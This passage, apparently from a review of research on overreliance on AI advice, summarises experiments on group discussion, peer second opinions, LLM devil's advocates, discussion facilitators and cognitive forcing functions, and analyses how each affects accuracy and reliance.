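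In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions from peers who usually agreed with the AI had the opposite effect to the group chats, reducing overreliance by 12 points and raising underreliance by 6. With an AI that is 75% accurate, overreliance must fall by three points for each point of added underreliance to keep accuracy from dropping, and here it fell by only two. The formula predicts a loss of about one and a half points of accuracy, but the measured change was too small to distinguish from zero. On these figures, the second opinions would have improved accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about 66% of the time. Peers who disagreed with the AI more often lowered overreliance further, again without a significant change in accuracy.

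A peer's disagreement was poor evidence that the AI had made a mistake. Even the peers who most often agreed with the AI contradicted it in 18% of the cases where it was right, and in only 40% of those where it was wrong. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so it was correct in 57% of these disagreements. People still became less likely to follow it after a disagreement. They may have treated the disagreement as a sign of how good the AI was in general, without working out who was right about the review in front of them.

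A second experiment repeated the test with 516 people, some of whom were told that the second opinion came from another AI. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four versions, participants were significantly less accurate than people who saw no second opinion.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, those in the second-opinion conditions saw a peer's verdict only if they asked for it, and most never did. Across everyone who had the option, underreliance still rose, and the fall in overreliance was not significant. Among the 31 people who did consult peers with high agreement, overreliance was 47%, against 61% for similar people without the option, and judging by their accuracy, underreliance hardly changed. This would be a clear improvement if it held up, but these people had chosen to consult peers. Lu and colleagues matched them with others on traits such as age, education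 and performance on a short reasoning test, but the matching cannot rule out a difference in how carefully they worked.

The recidivism groups' results may differ from Lu's because of what the other people had seen. Lu's peers formed their opinions before the AI could influence them, and the decision-maker was free to ignore those opinions. Members of the recidivism groups all saw the same prediction before they spoke, and then had to agree with one another. The tasks were also different, so comparing the two sets of experiments cannot isolate the cause.

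### Pairs with uncertain information

Groups do not always lean towards the AI's recommendations. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, asked 128 pairs to choose the best of ten travel routes. Each person chose alone, then compared answers with a partner. The pair then saw a suggestion from an AI that was right in two out of three tasks, and agreed on a final route.

When the information about things like weather and traffic was exact, pairs agreed with the AI 65% of the time and chose the right route 91% of the time. The AI was right 67% of the time, so their rate of agreement was close to ideal. When some of the facts were given as ranges or probabilities instead, agreement fell to 43% and accuracy to 51%. The pairs would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They agreed with the AI so rarely that they must have rejected at least a third of its right answers.

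Making people weigh eight facts instead of four also lowered accuracy, from 79% to 62%, but did not significantly change agreement with the AI. Uncertainty seems to have made pairs distrust advice they needed. Nobody used the AI without a partner, so the experiment cannot show whether individuals would have made the same mistake.

### Groups with chatbots

The results of a small recent experiment run counter to those of the recidivism study. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to six groups of four. A simulated chatbot offered answers with explanations, 13 of them right and six wrong. Groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one, and did not differ significantly in how often they kept a wrong answer when the chatbot was right.

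Individuals finished with 69.1% of the puzzles right, about the same as the chatbot alone. Groups that saw the chatbot's answer before talking reached 78.9%, and groups that talked before seeing it reached 75%. With six groups, both the advantage over the chatbot alone and the difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

Two features of the experiment may have protected the groups. All the students first recorded a private answer, so the chatbot could not shape their first impressions. Logic puzzles also have solutions that one person can demonstrate to the rest. People in a chatroom cannot demonstrate that a stranger will commit another crime, so an algorithm can have more influence on their decision.

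In Natali and colleagues' study, the groups that talked first cut their errors from 38 to 32 through discussion alone, then to 19 after seeing the chatbot's answer and having another minute to talk. These figures seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that discussion with peers helps more than the AI does.

In an experiment by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then forecast it again after either talking to peers or consulting ChatGPT. According to Harvard Business Review (2025), those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. The experiment compared peers with AI, so it does not show how talking to peers would affect someone who already has AI advice. It also covered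 only one company's shares, so if the price then fell short of expectations, anything that made people less optimistic would have looked like better judgment.

The largest workplace experiment included teams with AI, but it measured the quality of ideas, not reliance on wrong advice. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Experts who did not know who had used AI rated the results. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Adding a partner therefore barely raised average quality for people who already had AI.

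Pairs without AI were best at choosing between ideas, which is closer to the problem of overreliance. Participants produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The people with AI still ended up with better ideas, because all five were better to begin with. This is slight evidence that AI may weaken the judgement that a partner would otherwise bring, but choosing the second-best of five good ideas is a much less serious failure than accepting a false statement.

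### Giving the AI a vote

Some designers go further and make the AI a full member of the group. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) formed ten committees, each with two English teachers and an AI that scored essays. Each committee ranked three student essays, discussed them by video call and then voted, with the majority deciding each place in the ranking. A hidden researcher chose when the AI spoke and which of its prepared types of reply it gave.

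The teachers thought the AI could make the result more objective, but they treated it as a secondary member. They complained that it could not take in their arguments or build on what others had said, both of which current language models can do. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often the committees accepted the AI's mistakes.

When a committee of two people and one AI decides by majority vote, the AI settles every two-option question on which the people disagree, however fluent it is. Some of the recidivism groups let the AI settle disagreements out of impatience, and this voting rule makes that official procedure. If each person is right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, and the three vote independently, the committee adopts 64% of the AI's wrong answers, because it rejects them only when both people oppose them. It rejects the AI's right answers only when both people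 are wrong, which happens 16% of the time. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the committee is right 72% of the time, which is better than either person but worse than the AI alone. Replacing the AI with a third person of the same ability would lower the committee's accuracy to 65%.

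## AI devil's advocates in group discussions

When nobody in a group objects to a recommendation, the group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against it, whether or not that person believes the objection. Researchers studied people in this role long before they gave it to an AI.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Human devil's advocates have often improved decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), citing a 1990 review, report that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people without one. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) had groups work on a case problem, either face to face or by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups that worked from expert advice without organised disagreement. They also did better than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which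 members debate a plan against a counter-plan. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the same two methods in 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions for their plans but took longer to draw the plans up.

Sincere dissent seems to work better still. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared it with assigned devil's advocacy, using identical arguments for both, in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from other group members but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of these supposed members shared the participant's preference for a low award. In some versions, another argued for a high award, either from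 conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate in an earlier comparison mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. The paper's own experiment varied what people knew about the advocate's real opinion and measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissenters did better than every kind of devil's advocate, even one known to agree with the assigned argument, which suggests that the assignment itself weakens an objection. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth said that real disagreement stimulates thought, whereas "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

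*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found a similar result with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups really disagreed about the best option and others agreed from the start, and some had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred.

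None of these experiments involved advice from an AI. With an AI critic, no member has to risk their standing in the group by objecting. But an AI that objects on instruction is still an assigned dissenter, so Nemeth's results give reason to expect it to help less than a colleague who actually disagrees.

### An AI critic in the recidivism task

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old, as the devil's advocate. Their 350 participants, in 120 groups of two or three, again predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. This time each person made a prediction before seeing the one from a model called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case in a text chat, and members gave their final predictions. The majority decided, whereas the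 earlier groups had to be unanimous.

The researchers removed Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from RiskComp's training data. In a test, its accuracy was 66% overall but only 48% for defendants of the kind removed. AI systems are often less accurate on cases unlike those in their training data.

Participants had little warning of the problem, because their eight practice cases included nobody of the missing kind and RiskComp was right about six of the eight. On the eight cases that counted, two of which were of the missing kind, its accuracy averaged about 56%. At that accuracy the break-even ratio is only 1.3, so a remedy that made groups more sceptical had an unusually good chance of helping.

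Each critic opposed either RiskComp's recommendation or the prediction that most members had first made. Some critics posted three short criticisms when the discussion opened and nothing after that, while interactive critics took part throughout. An interactive critic checked whether each member's message analysed the case and supported the answer the critic opposed. If the message did both, the critic replied with a sentence or two questioning the reasoning.

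Groups judged different defendants, so the researchers compared each group's result on a case with the average for all groups that judged that case. The table gives the differences from groups without a critic, in standard deviations. For a decision that is either right or wrong, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations equals at most about five percentage points.

| AI critic | Groups | Accuracy | Following right advice | Following wrong advice |
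|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Opposes the AI, interactive | 28 | +0.135 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Opposes the AI, opening criticisms only | 28 | No significant change | +0.200 (marginal) | No significant change |
| Opposes the majority, interactive | 17 | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Opposes the majority, opening criticisms only | 23 | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

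The interactive critic of the AI raised accuracy by an estimated seven percentage points at most, or roughly half an extra right decision per group over eight cases. The data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from almost zero to about 13 points. Chiang and colleagues describe the gain as more appropriate reliance, but groups did not become significantly better at either following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. It is therefore unclear whether they caught more of RiskComp's mistakes or accepted more of its good advice.

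Chance alone would produce a gain this large about five times in a hundred. But the researchers compared four critics with the control groups, and the probability that at least one comparison would show such a gain by chance is about 18 in a hundred. The result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

Oddly, groups that began by reading three criticisms of RiskComp's answer followed its advice slightly more often when it was right, which reduced underreliance by up to ten points. Members may have answered the criticisms and become surer of the recommendation, much as Nemeth's participants strengthened their existing views when they faced a devil's advocate. The difference may also be due to chance, which would produce one this large about six times in a hundred if the criticisms had no effect.

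No critic significantly reduced overreliance, the problem that prompted the experiment. On average, groups with interactive critics followed wrong advice only about two percentage points less often than groups that received just opening criticisms.

The critics also did little where RiskComp was weakest. The gain from the interactive critic of the AI came mainly from the kinds of defendant included in RiskComp's training data. Each group judged only two defendants of the kind missing from that data, so the estimates for them are rough. The critic was also poorly equipped to help with these defendants, because it received only the defendant's profile and RiskComp's prediction, and nothing about how the researchers had trained the model. In one group, the opening criticisms included the question "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" The model was biased against them, but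 the critic had no evidence to offer, and members had no way to tell this good question from a routine one.

Members of the groups with the best-performing critic rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5. They also rated their teammates' information least useful, at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without a critic. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. Their lower confidence may also have been more realistic, given how difficult the task was.

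These groups wrote about 200 more words than groups without a critic. No other group received a neutral prompt to keep talking, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the objections from the effect of a longer discussion. Judging from the chat logs, both could matter. Interactive critics sometimes invited quiet members to speak and corrected mistakes about the case. For example, one pointed out that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile. They also repeated themselves, asked about facts that were not in the profile, and sometimes replied so slowly that the conversation had moved on. One participant proposed ignoring the critic.

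### Opposing the AI or the majority

Reoffending is a yes-or-no prediction, so when most members agree with RiskComp, a critic of the AI and a critic of the majority argue for the same answer. When most members disagree with RiskComp, the critic of the AI argues for the majority's answer, while the critic of the majority argues for RiskComp's and so encourages the group to accept advice it was about to reject.

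A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that groups without a critic always adopt their first majority view, which agrees with the AI 60% of the time when the AI is wrong and 70% of the time when it is right. Suppose also that when a critic argues against the majority, it changes the decision a fifth of the time, whether or not the majority is right.

| Critic | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy with a 56% AI |
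|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| Opposes the AI | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| Opposes the majority | 56% | 38% | 54% |

A critic that opposes the AI cuts overreliance by 12 points, while an equally persuasive critic that opposes the majority cuts it by only four. Aiming the objections at the AI is therefore the better choice for a designer mainly worried about overreliance. In the experiment itself, groups whose critic opposed the AI were at most about four points more accurate than groups whose critic opposed the majority, a difference that chance would produce about 6% of the time.

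Chiang and colleagues suggest other reasons why opposing the majority had so little effect. GPT-3.5 may not have argued well enough to change people's minds. Criticism of the members' own view may also have lowered their confidence and made them less willing to talk, whereas criticism of the AI's prediction embarrasses nobody in the group. Discussions with the interactive critic were indeed shorter when it opposed the majority than when it opposed the AI.

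In the model, both critics make groups less accurate because they overturn good decisions as readily as bad ones. To pass the break-even test, a critic has to be more persuasive when the group is about to make a mistake than when it is about to decide correctly.

### Objecting to every recommendation

RiskComp's critics objected to every recommendation it made, right or wrong, so an objection was not evidence of a mistake. If an AI is wrong 25% of the time and a critic always objects, a recommendation the critic objects to is still 25% likely to be wrong.

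A selective critic would be more informative. Suppose an AI makes 400 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a critic objects to 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. Overall, 25% of the recommendations are wrong, compared with 40% of those the critic objects to and 16% of the rest. Most of the objections are still mistaken, but they give group members a reason to check those recommendations more carefully.

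A critic that objects to every AI recommendation can still help if its arguments are stronger when the AI is wrong and group members notice the difference. That is unlikely when the critic has only the same few facts about a defendant as everyone else. Its objections might also help by making people think for longer. But the word "Verify" had no significant effect when it appeared with every directive in Skitka's flight simulator, and people may learn to ignore any warning that never varies.

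*Beyond Recommender* tested the effect of constant AI objections on people working alone. Its 140 participants sorted short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People without help were about 80% accurate at this task. Each participant answered, received help from an AI, and answered again. The researchers told participants that the AI was 65% or 90% accurate, depending on the version they saw.

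The AI played one of three roles. As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted the words for and against every category and marked two as likely, without choosing between them. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only the words that counted against the person's own answer and marked one alternative, even when the underlying model's prediction matched that answer.

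With the AI that was 90% accurate, people were most accurate when it recommended an answer, and significantly less accurate when it acted as an analyser or a devil's advocate. With the AI that was 65% accurate, people were most accurate when it acted as an analyser, although only the difference from the devil's advocate was statistically significant. The analyser also reduced overreliance compared with the recommender, without the rise in underreliance that the devil's advocate caused. People who are better at the task than the AI may benefit more from seeing its evidence than its recommendation.

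The overreliance figures need careful interpretation. The analyser and the devil's advocate never displayed the AI's choice, so participants could not accept or reject it. The researchers instead counted each participant's wrong final answers on the items the AI also got wrong. The AI with 90% accuracy was wrong on only two of the 20 items, so each participant's score could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

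The devil's advocate also hid whether the AI agreed with a person's answer, which is useful information. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When both choose the same one of three categories, they will be right about 99% of the time. Reporting that agreement would have given people good reason to keep their answers. The devil's advocate criticised those answers like any others, which helps to explain why it raised underreliance. Participants were reluctant to keep using it, whichever AI was behind it.

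*Beyond Recommender* proposes that an AI recommend an answer when it is confident and only analyse the options when it is not. An AI devil's advocate could follow a similar rule and object only to low-confidence recommendations. Its objections would help people find mistakes, provided the recommending AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low. The rule would miss confident mistakes, which an AI can easily make on cases unlike its training data.

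### Juniors, seniors and an AI that dissents

A group may already contain a sincere dissenter who is afraid to speak. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) at UNIST, a South Korean university, tried using AI critics to make it easier for junior members to disagree. They put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Their instructions stressed the company's stability, while the junior's called for a bold choice that would show results, so the junior was usually outnumbered.

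Each group decided by text chat whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. In one of the two discussions, GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Members' sense that they could safely disagree rose from 5.38 to 5.65, but this change was not significant.

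The team also designed a way for juniors to dissent anonymously. The junior sends a private message to the AI, which rewrites it and posts it to the group as its own opinion. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) predicted that this would make juniors feel safer. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the design with 96 people in 24 groups. In half the groups, the AI posted only its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's messages, mixed in with its own so that nobody could tell them apart. The seniors did not know the relay existed.

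| Juniors' average ratings, out of 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Anonymous relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors felt less safe and more marginalised with the relay than without any AI, while seniors' ratings hardly changed. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, but the relay's effects on them were large enough to be statistically significant.

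The two experiments are probably not independent, because the later study seems to include the earlier groups. Both papers give the same average safety rating, 4.08, and the same spread for juniors who saw AI counterarguments. If the groups do overlap, the earlier paper allows a fairer comparison, based on how each group's rating changed. The rating rose from 3.67 without the AI to 4.08 with it for those juniors, while juniors who used the relay must have started at about 4.83 before falling to 3.17.

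Interviews suggest why the relay backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". A junior had hoped the AI would win more recognition for their opinion and felt intimidated when it did not. The relay made sincere objections look like assigned ones, which Nemeth found less effective. It also gave juniors more to do, since they had to follow the discussion, write to the AI, and wait up to eight messages for it to post.

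The interventions left the decisions largely unchanged. Groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time, and one junior saw no point in using the AI if the outcome would be the same. Neither task had a correct answer, so nobody can say whether giving juniors more influence would have improved the decisions. The AI also made no recommendation for groups to accept or reject, so these experiments measured how people feel about disagreeing, not overreliance.

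In the recidivism experiment too, how members felt did not match how well they decided. The critic with the best results left members least satisfied with their teamwork. An organisation that chose between critics by surveying their users could easily pick one that makes meetings more pleasant without improving decisions.

### A facilitator that waits for quick agreement

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built an AI that objects only when the discussion seems to need it. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each member saw six facts about every candidate, four that the whole group saw and two that no one else did. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best choice becomes clear only when members pool what they know.

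After each message, GPT-5 scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by presenting an alternative. The score for playing devil's advocate rose when members agreed quickly without considering other candidates. The system posted the highest-scoring intervention if its score was above 70 out of 100. The system had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not determine which choice was correct.

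All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without the facilitator, in 26 of 46 (56.5%) with a facilitator that wrote to the whole group, and in 26 of 46 with one that wrote to each member privately. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time.

A group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous, and the facilitator also made unanimity more likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last dissenter in groups where two members already had the right answer. Better information sharing explains at most part of the improvement. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but they succeeded as often as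 groups with the shared facilitator.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the devil's advocate because most participants also received summaries. The task also gave each member facts that favoured a different candidate, so the groups began with sincere disagreement. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had studied 135 groups on a similar task and concluded that such disagreement leads to better decisions. A group whose members have all just accepted an AI's recommendation lacks that advantage.

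These groups had no recommendation to accept, so the results show that an AI can improve a discussion, but not that it can reduce overreliance. The trigger could still help reduce it, because members can learn from an objection prompted by quick agreement that they have not yet considered the alternatives. They cannot learn this from an AI that objects to every recommendation. The trigger would help most if groups agreed faster on the AI's wrong recommendations than on its right ones, but they may agree just as quickly on a plausible mistake as on a correct answer.

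Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on all eight questions about using it, and seven of the differences were significant. Some who received private messages disliked that other members saw different ones. Participants rated workload and the discussion itself similarly with and without a facilitator. These groups therefore made better decisions without the drop in satisfaction seen with the best critic in the recidivism task.

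## The 2021 experiment with cognitive forcing functions

A cognitive forcing function adds a step to a decision, such as a pause, that makes it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. The person still decides alone, without a second reader or an AI critic. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied this idea from medicine to AI advice. Their forcing designs helped people catch an AI's mistakes, but people who used them were no more accurate overall than people who only saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation.

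### From cash machines to diagnosis

Forcing functions began as physical constraints that make a particular mistake impossible. The psychologist Donald Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), illustrated them with anecdotes about ordinary objects. Wan and Bolton, in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, give the example of cars that will not start unless the fuel cap is in place, so that nobody drives away with the nozzle still in the tank. Similarly, a cash machine can hold back the money until the customer takes the card, so the customer doesn't have to remember to take it.

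Medicine has a few constraints this strict. If a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards, nobody there can inject one by mistake. In *Cognitive debiasing 2*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) put that at the strict end of a range that runs through "if this, then this" rules to encouragement. Cognitive forcing is much weaker than removing the solutions because it relies on clinicians to step back and consider alternatives, and they can do that conscientiously and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

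Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, had proposed this for emergency departments in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). His strategies were habits that doctors would learn in training and then apply on their own. Checklists rely less on memory. *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (2011), by Ely, Graber and Croskerry, proposes that doctors use them for diagnosis. According to the paper, airlines adopted checklists after a Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because the pilot had forgotten to release the elevator locks. One item on the paper's general checklist for doctors is a diagnostic "time-out". Before settling on a diagnosis, the doctor pauses to ask why it couldn't be something else, or imagines that the diagnosis was wrong and asks what they missed.

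Ely describes a 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease who came to the clinic short of breath. Treatment cleared her wheezing but not her breathlessness, and a checklist prompted the doctors to order a blood test that led them to find clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues warn that in many other cases the checklist changed nothing, and in many it led to further tests that came back negative. This warning applies equally to AI advice.

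The theory behind cognitive forcing functions divides thinking into two kinds. Fast thinking is effortless and largely unconscious, and works by recognising patterns, while slow thinking is deliberate and takes effort. Fast thinking can be very good. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities with about 70% accuracy after seeing an image for a fifth of a second. But fast thinking goes wrong when a case looks familiar and isn't, so a forcing function is supposed to make the person think slowly before acting.

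Results in medicine have been modest. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies and found small improvements in accuracy. A 2018 experiment found no improvement (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*). One likely reason is that many diagnostic errors don't come from haste. According to a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as cognitive biases do. A pause gives doctors time to use what they know, but it won't help them recognize a disease they have never heard of.

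Buçinca and colleagues thought the theory could explain why, in several experiments, showing people an AI's explanations did not reduce overreliance. Designers had hoped that people would read the explanation, spot the bad reasoning and reject the bad recommendation. But checking every explanation is hard work, and Buçinca and colleagues proposed that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and use it to decide whether to follow the AI. They also proposed that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. If so, better explanations would do little good unless something made people read them.

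### The meal task

Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, their task was to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten items, so someone guessing at random would find the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

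The AI was simulated, and it was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases it failed to recognise the highest-carbohydrate item on the plate and suggested replacing the second highest, which contained few carbohydrates.

| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion immediately, with the ingredients it had recognised, its top four replacements, and the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each |
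| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's percentage confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand (forcing) | The suggestion and explanation only after clicking a button |
| Update (forcing) | No advice until they had answered, then the suggestion and explanation, with a chance to change the answer |
| Wait (forcing) | A message that the AI was processing the image, shown for 30 seconds, then the suggestion and explanation |

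The researchers had a different reason for each forcing design. People who ask for advice might pay more attention to it. People who have already answered might want to know why the AI disagrees. People who have to wait might form their own view first and then check the explanation against it.

Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, each with a different design. The first question in a block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12. Some blocks used exploratory designs that the paper does not report. The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 49 because more than 55% of their answers included ingredients that weren't on the plate. They also excluded 12 who had seen only exploratory designs, which left 199.

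### When the AI was wrong

For most comparisons, Buçinca and colleagues pooled the two explanation designs and the three forcing designs.

| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
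| Both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

In cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people working without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people who saw the suggestion with its explanation found it only 8% of the time. Cognitive forcing functions raised that to 27% and cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, both statistically significant changes. This recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice, but participants still did significantly worse than without AI.

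Forcing functions clearly reduced overreliance only for the first of the two choices. Participants copied both the wrong ingredient and the AI's replacement for it in 30% of cases with explanations and 26% with forcing functions, a difference that was not significant. They got both choices right significantly more often with forcing functions, but only 9% of the time.

These mistakes were also unusually easy to spot. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see something was missing. Forcing may help less when the explanation gives no sign of the error, as when an AI recognises everything in an image but draws the wrong conclusion.

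The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure of performance, and neither did the two explanation designs. The reported numbers of answers imply that only about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a first judgement or a button. Later experiments have tested forcing in other tasks, and some have asked clinicians to judge before seeing the AI's suggestion.

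### When the AI was right

Forcing didn't raise overall accuracy, even though it helped so much with wrong advice. Participants found the right ingredient in 57% of all cases with forcing and 56% with explanations, and got both choices right in 33% and 35%. Neither difference was significant. People with forcing probably also rejected more good advice, which offset the gain.

The paper does not report accuracy separately for the questions the AI got right, but the published averages allow us to calculate it roughly. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. With explanations, participants answered 8% of those questions correctly, which contributes 2 points to their overall accuracy of 56%. The other 54 points come from the three-quarters of questions the AI got right, so accuracy on those was about 54/0.75, or 72%. With forcing, participants were right on 27% of the questions the AI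 got wrong and 57% overall, so the same calculation gives (57 − 0.25 × 27)/0.75, or about 67%.

| Right ingredient | Explanations | Forcing | Change | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (25% of questions) | 8% | 27% | +19 points | +4.75 points |
| AI right (75% of questions) | 72% | 67% | −5 points | −3.75 points |
| All questions | 56% | 57% | +1 point | +1 point |

Forcing thus seems to have increased underreliance by about five points, which cancelled most of the gain. These figures come from rounded and statistically adjusted averages, and they are uncertain enough that the true loss could be zero or twice as large.

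The design narrowly passes the break-even test. Its ratio of gain to loss was nearly 4, and the break-even ratio is 3 when the AI is right 75% of the time. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing would start to reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, participants would find the right ingredient in about 66% of cases with explanations and 63% with forcing.

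Forcing made people better at choosing when to follow the AI, not just more likely to ignore it. Suppose the AI's advice were hidden on a random 46% of questions and shown with an explanation on the rest. People would then catch as many of its mistakes as they did with forcing, because 46% of 49 plus 54% of 8 is about 27. But their overall accuracy would fall to about 50%, since people without AI were right only 42% of the time. Participants with forcing were right 57% of the time, so they must have kept much more of the good advice than random hiding would have allowed. Guo and colleagues call this ability discrimination, and group discussion failed to improve it in the recidivism experiment.

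The improvement was still small compared with what was possible. A participant who copied the AI's ingredient every time would have scored 75%, about 18 points more than the average participant with forcing functions.

### What users thought of it

Participants rated each design on five-point scales.

| Average rating, out of 5 | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
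| Trust in the AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The only significant difference in people's ratings was that they found the forcing designs more complex than the explanation designs. On average, they did not find the task harder, and they liked and trusted the forcing designs only slightly less.

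The stronger evidence of a downside comes from correlations. People who gave a design low ratings for trust, or who didn't want to use it often, tended to do better when the AI was wrong. People who found the task difficult also tended to do better in those cases, at least at choosing which ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, in which people least like the designs that protect them best.

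The correlations could also arise because people who catch an AI making mistakes have good reason to trust it less and want less of it. In that case, the low ratings came from noticing the errors rather than from a disagreeable design. Forcing could still be unpopular, but designers couldn't improve people's decisions just by making the software less pleasant to use.

The 2021 experiment found that cognitive forcing functions improved decisions only when the AI was wrong, and it did not show that stricter designs worked better than lighter ones. Later work has sometimes overstated these results. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies forcing to AI-assisted writing, describes the earlier finding as showing that stricter forcing functions improve decision quality at the expense of usability.

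Even a mild dislike could matter outside an experiment, where people can stop using a tool or click through its prompts. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. That would annoy people less often, but it would work only if the system could predict which recommendations are likely to be wrong, as with an AI critic that objects selectively.

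### Who benefited

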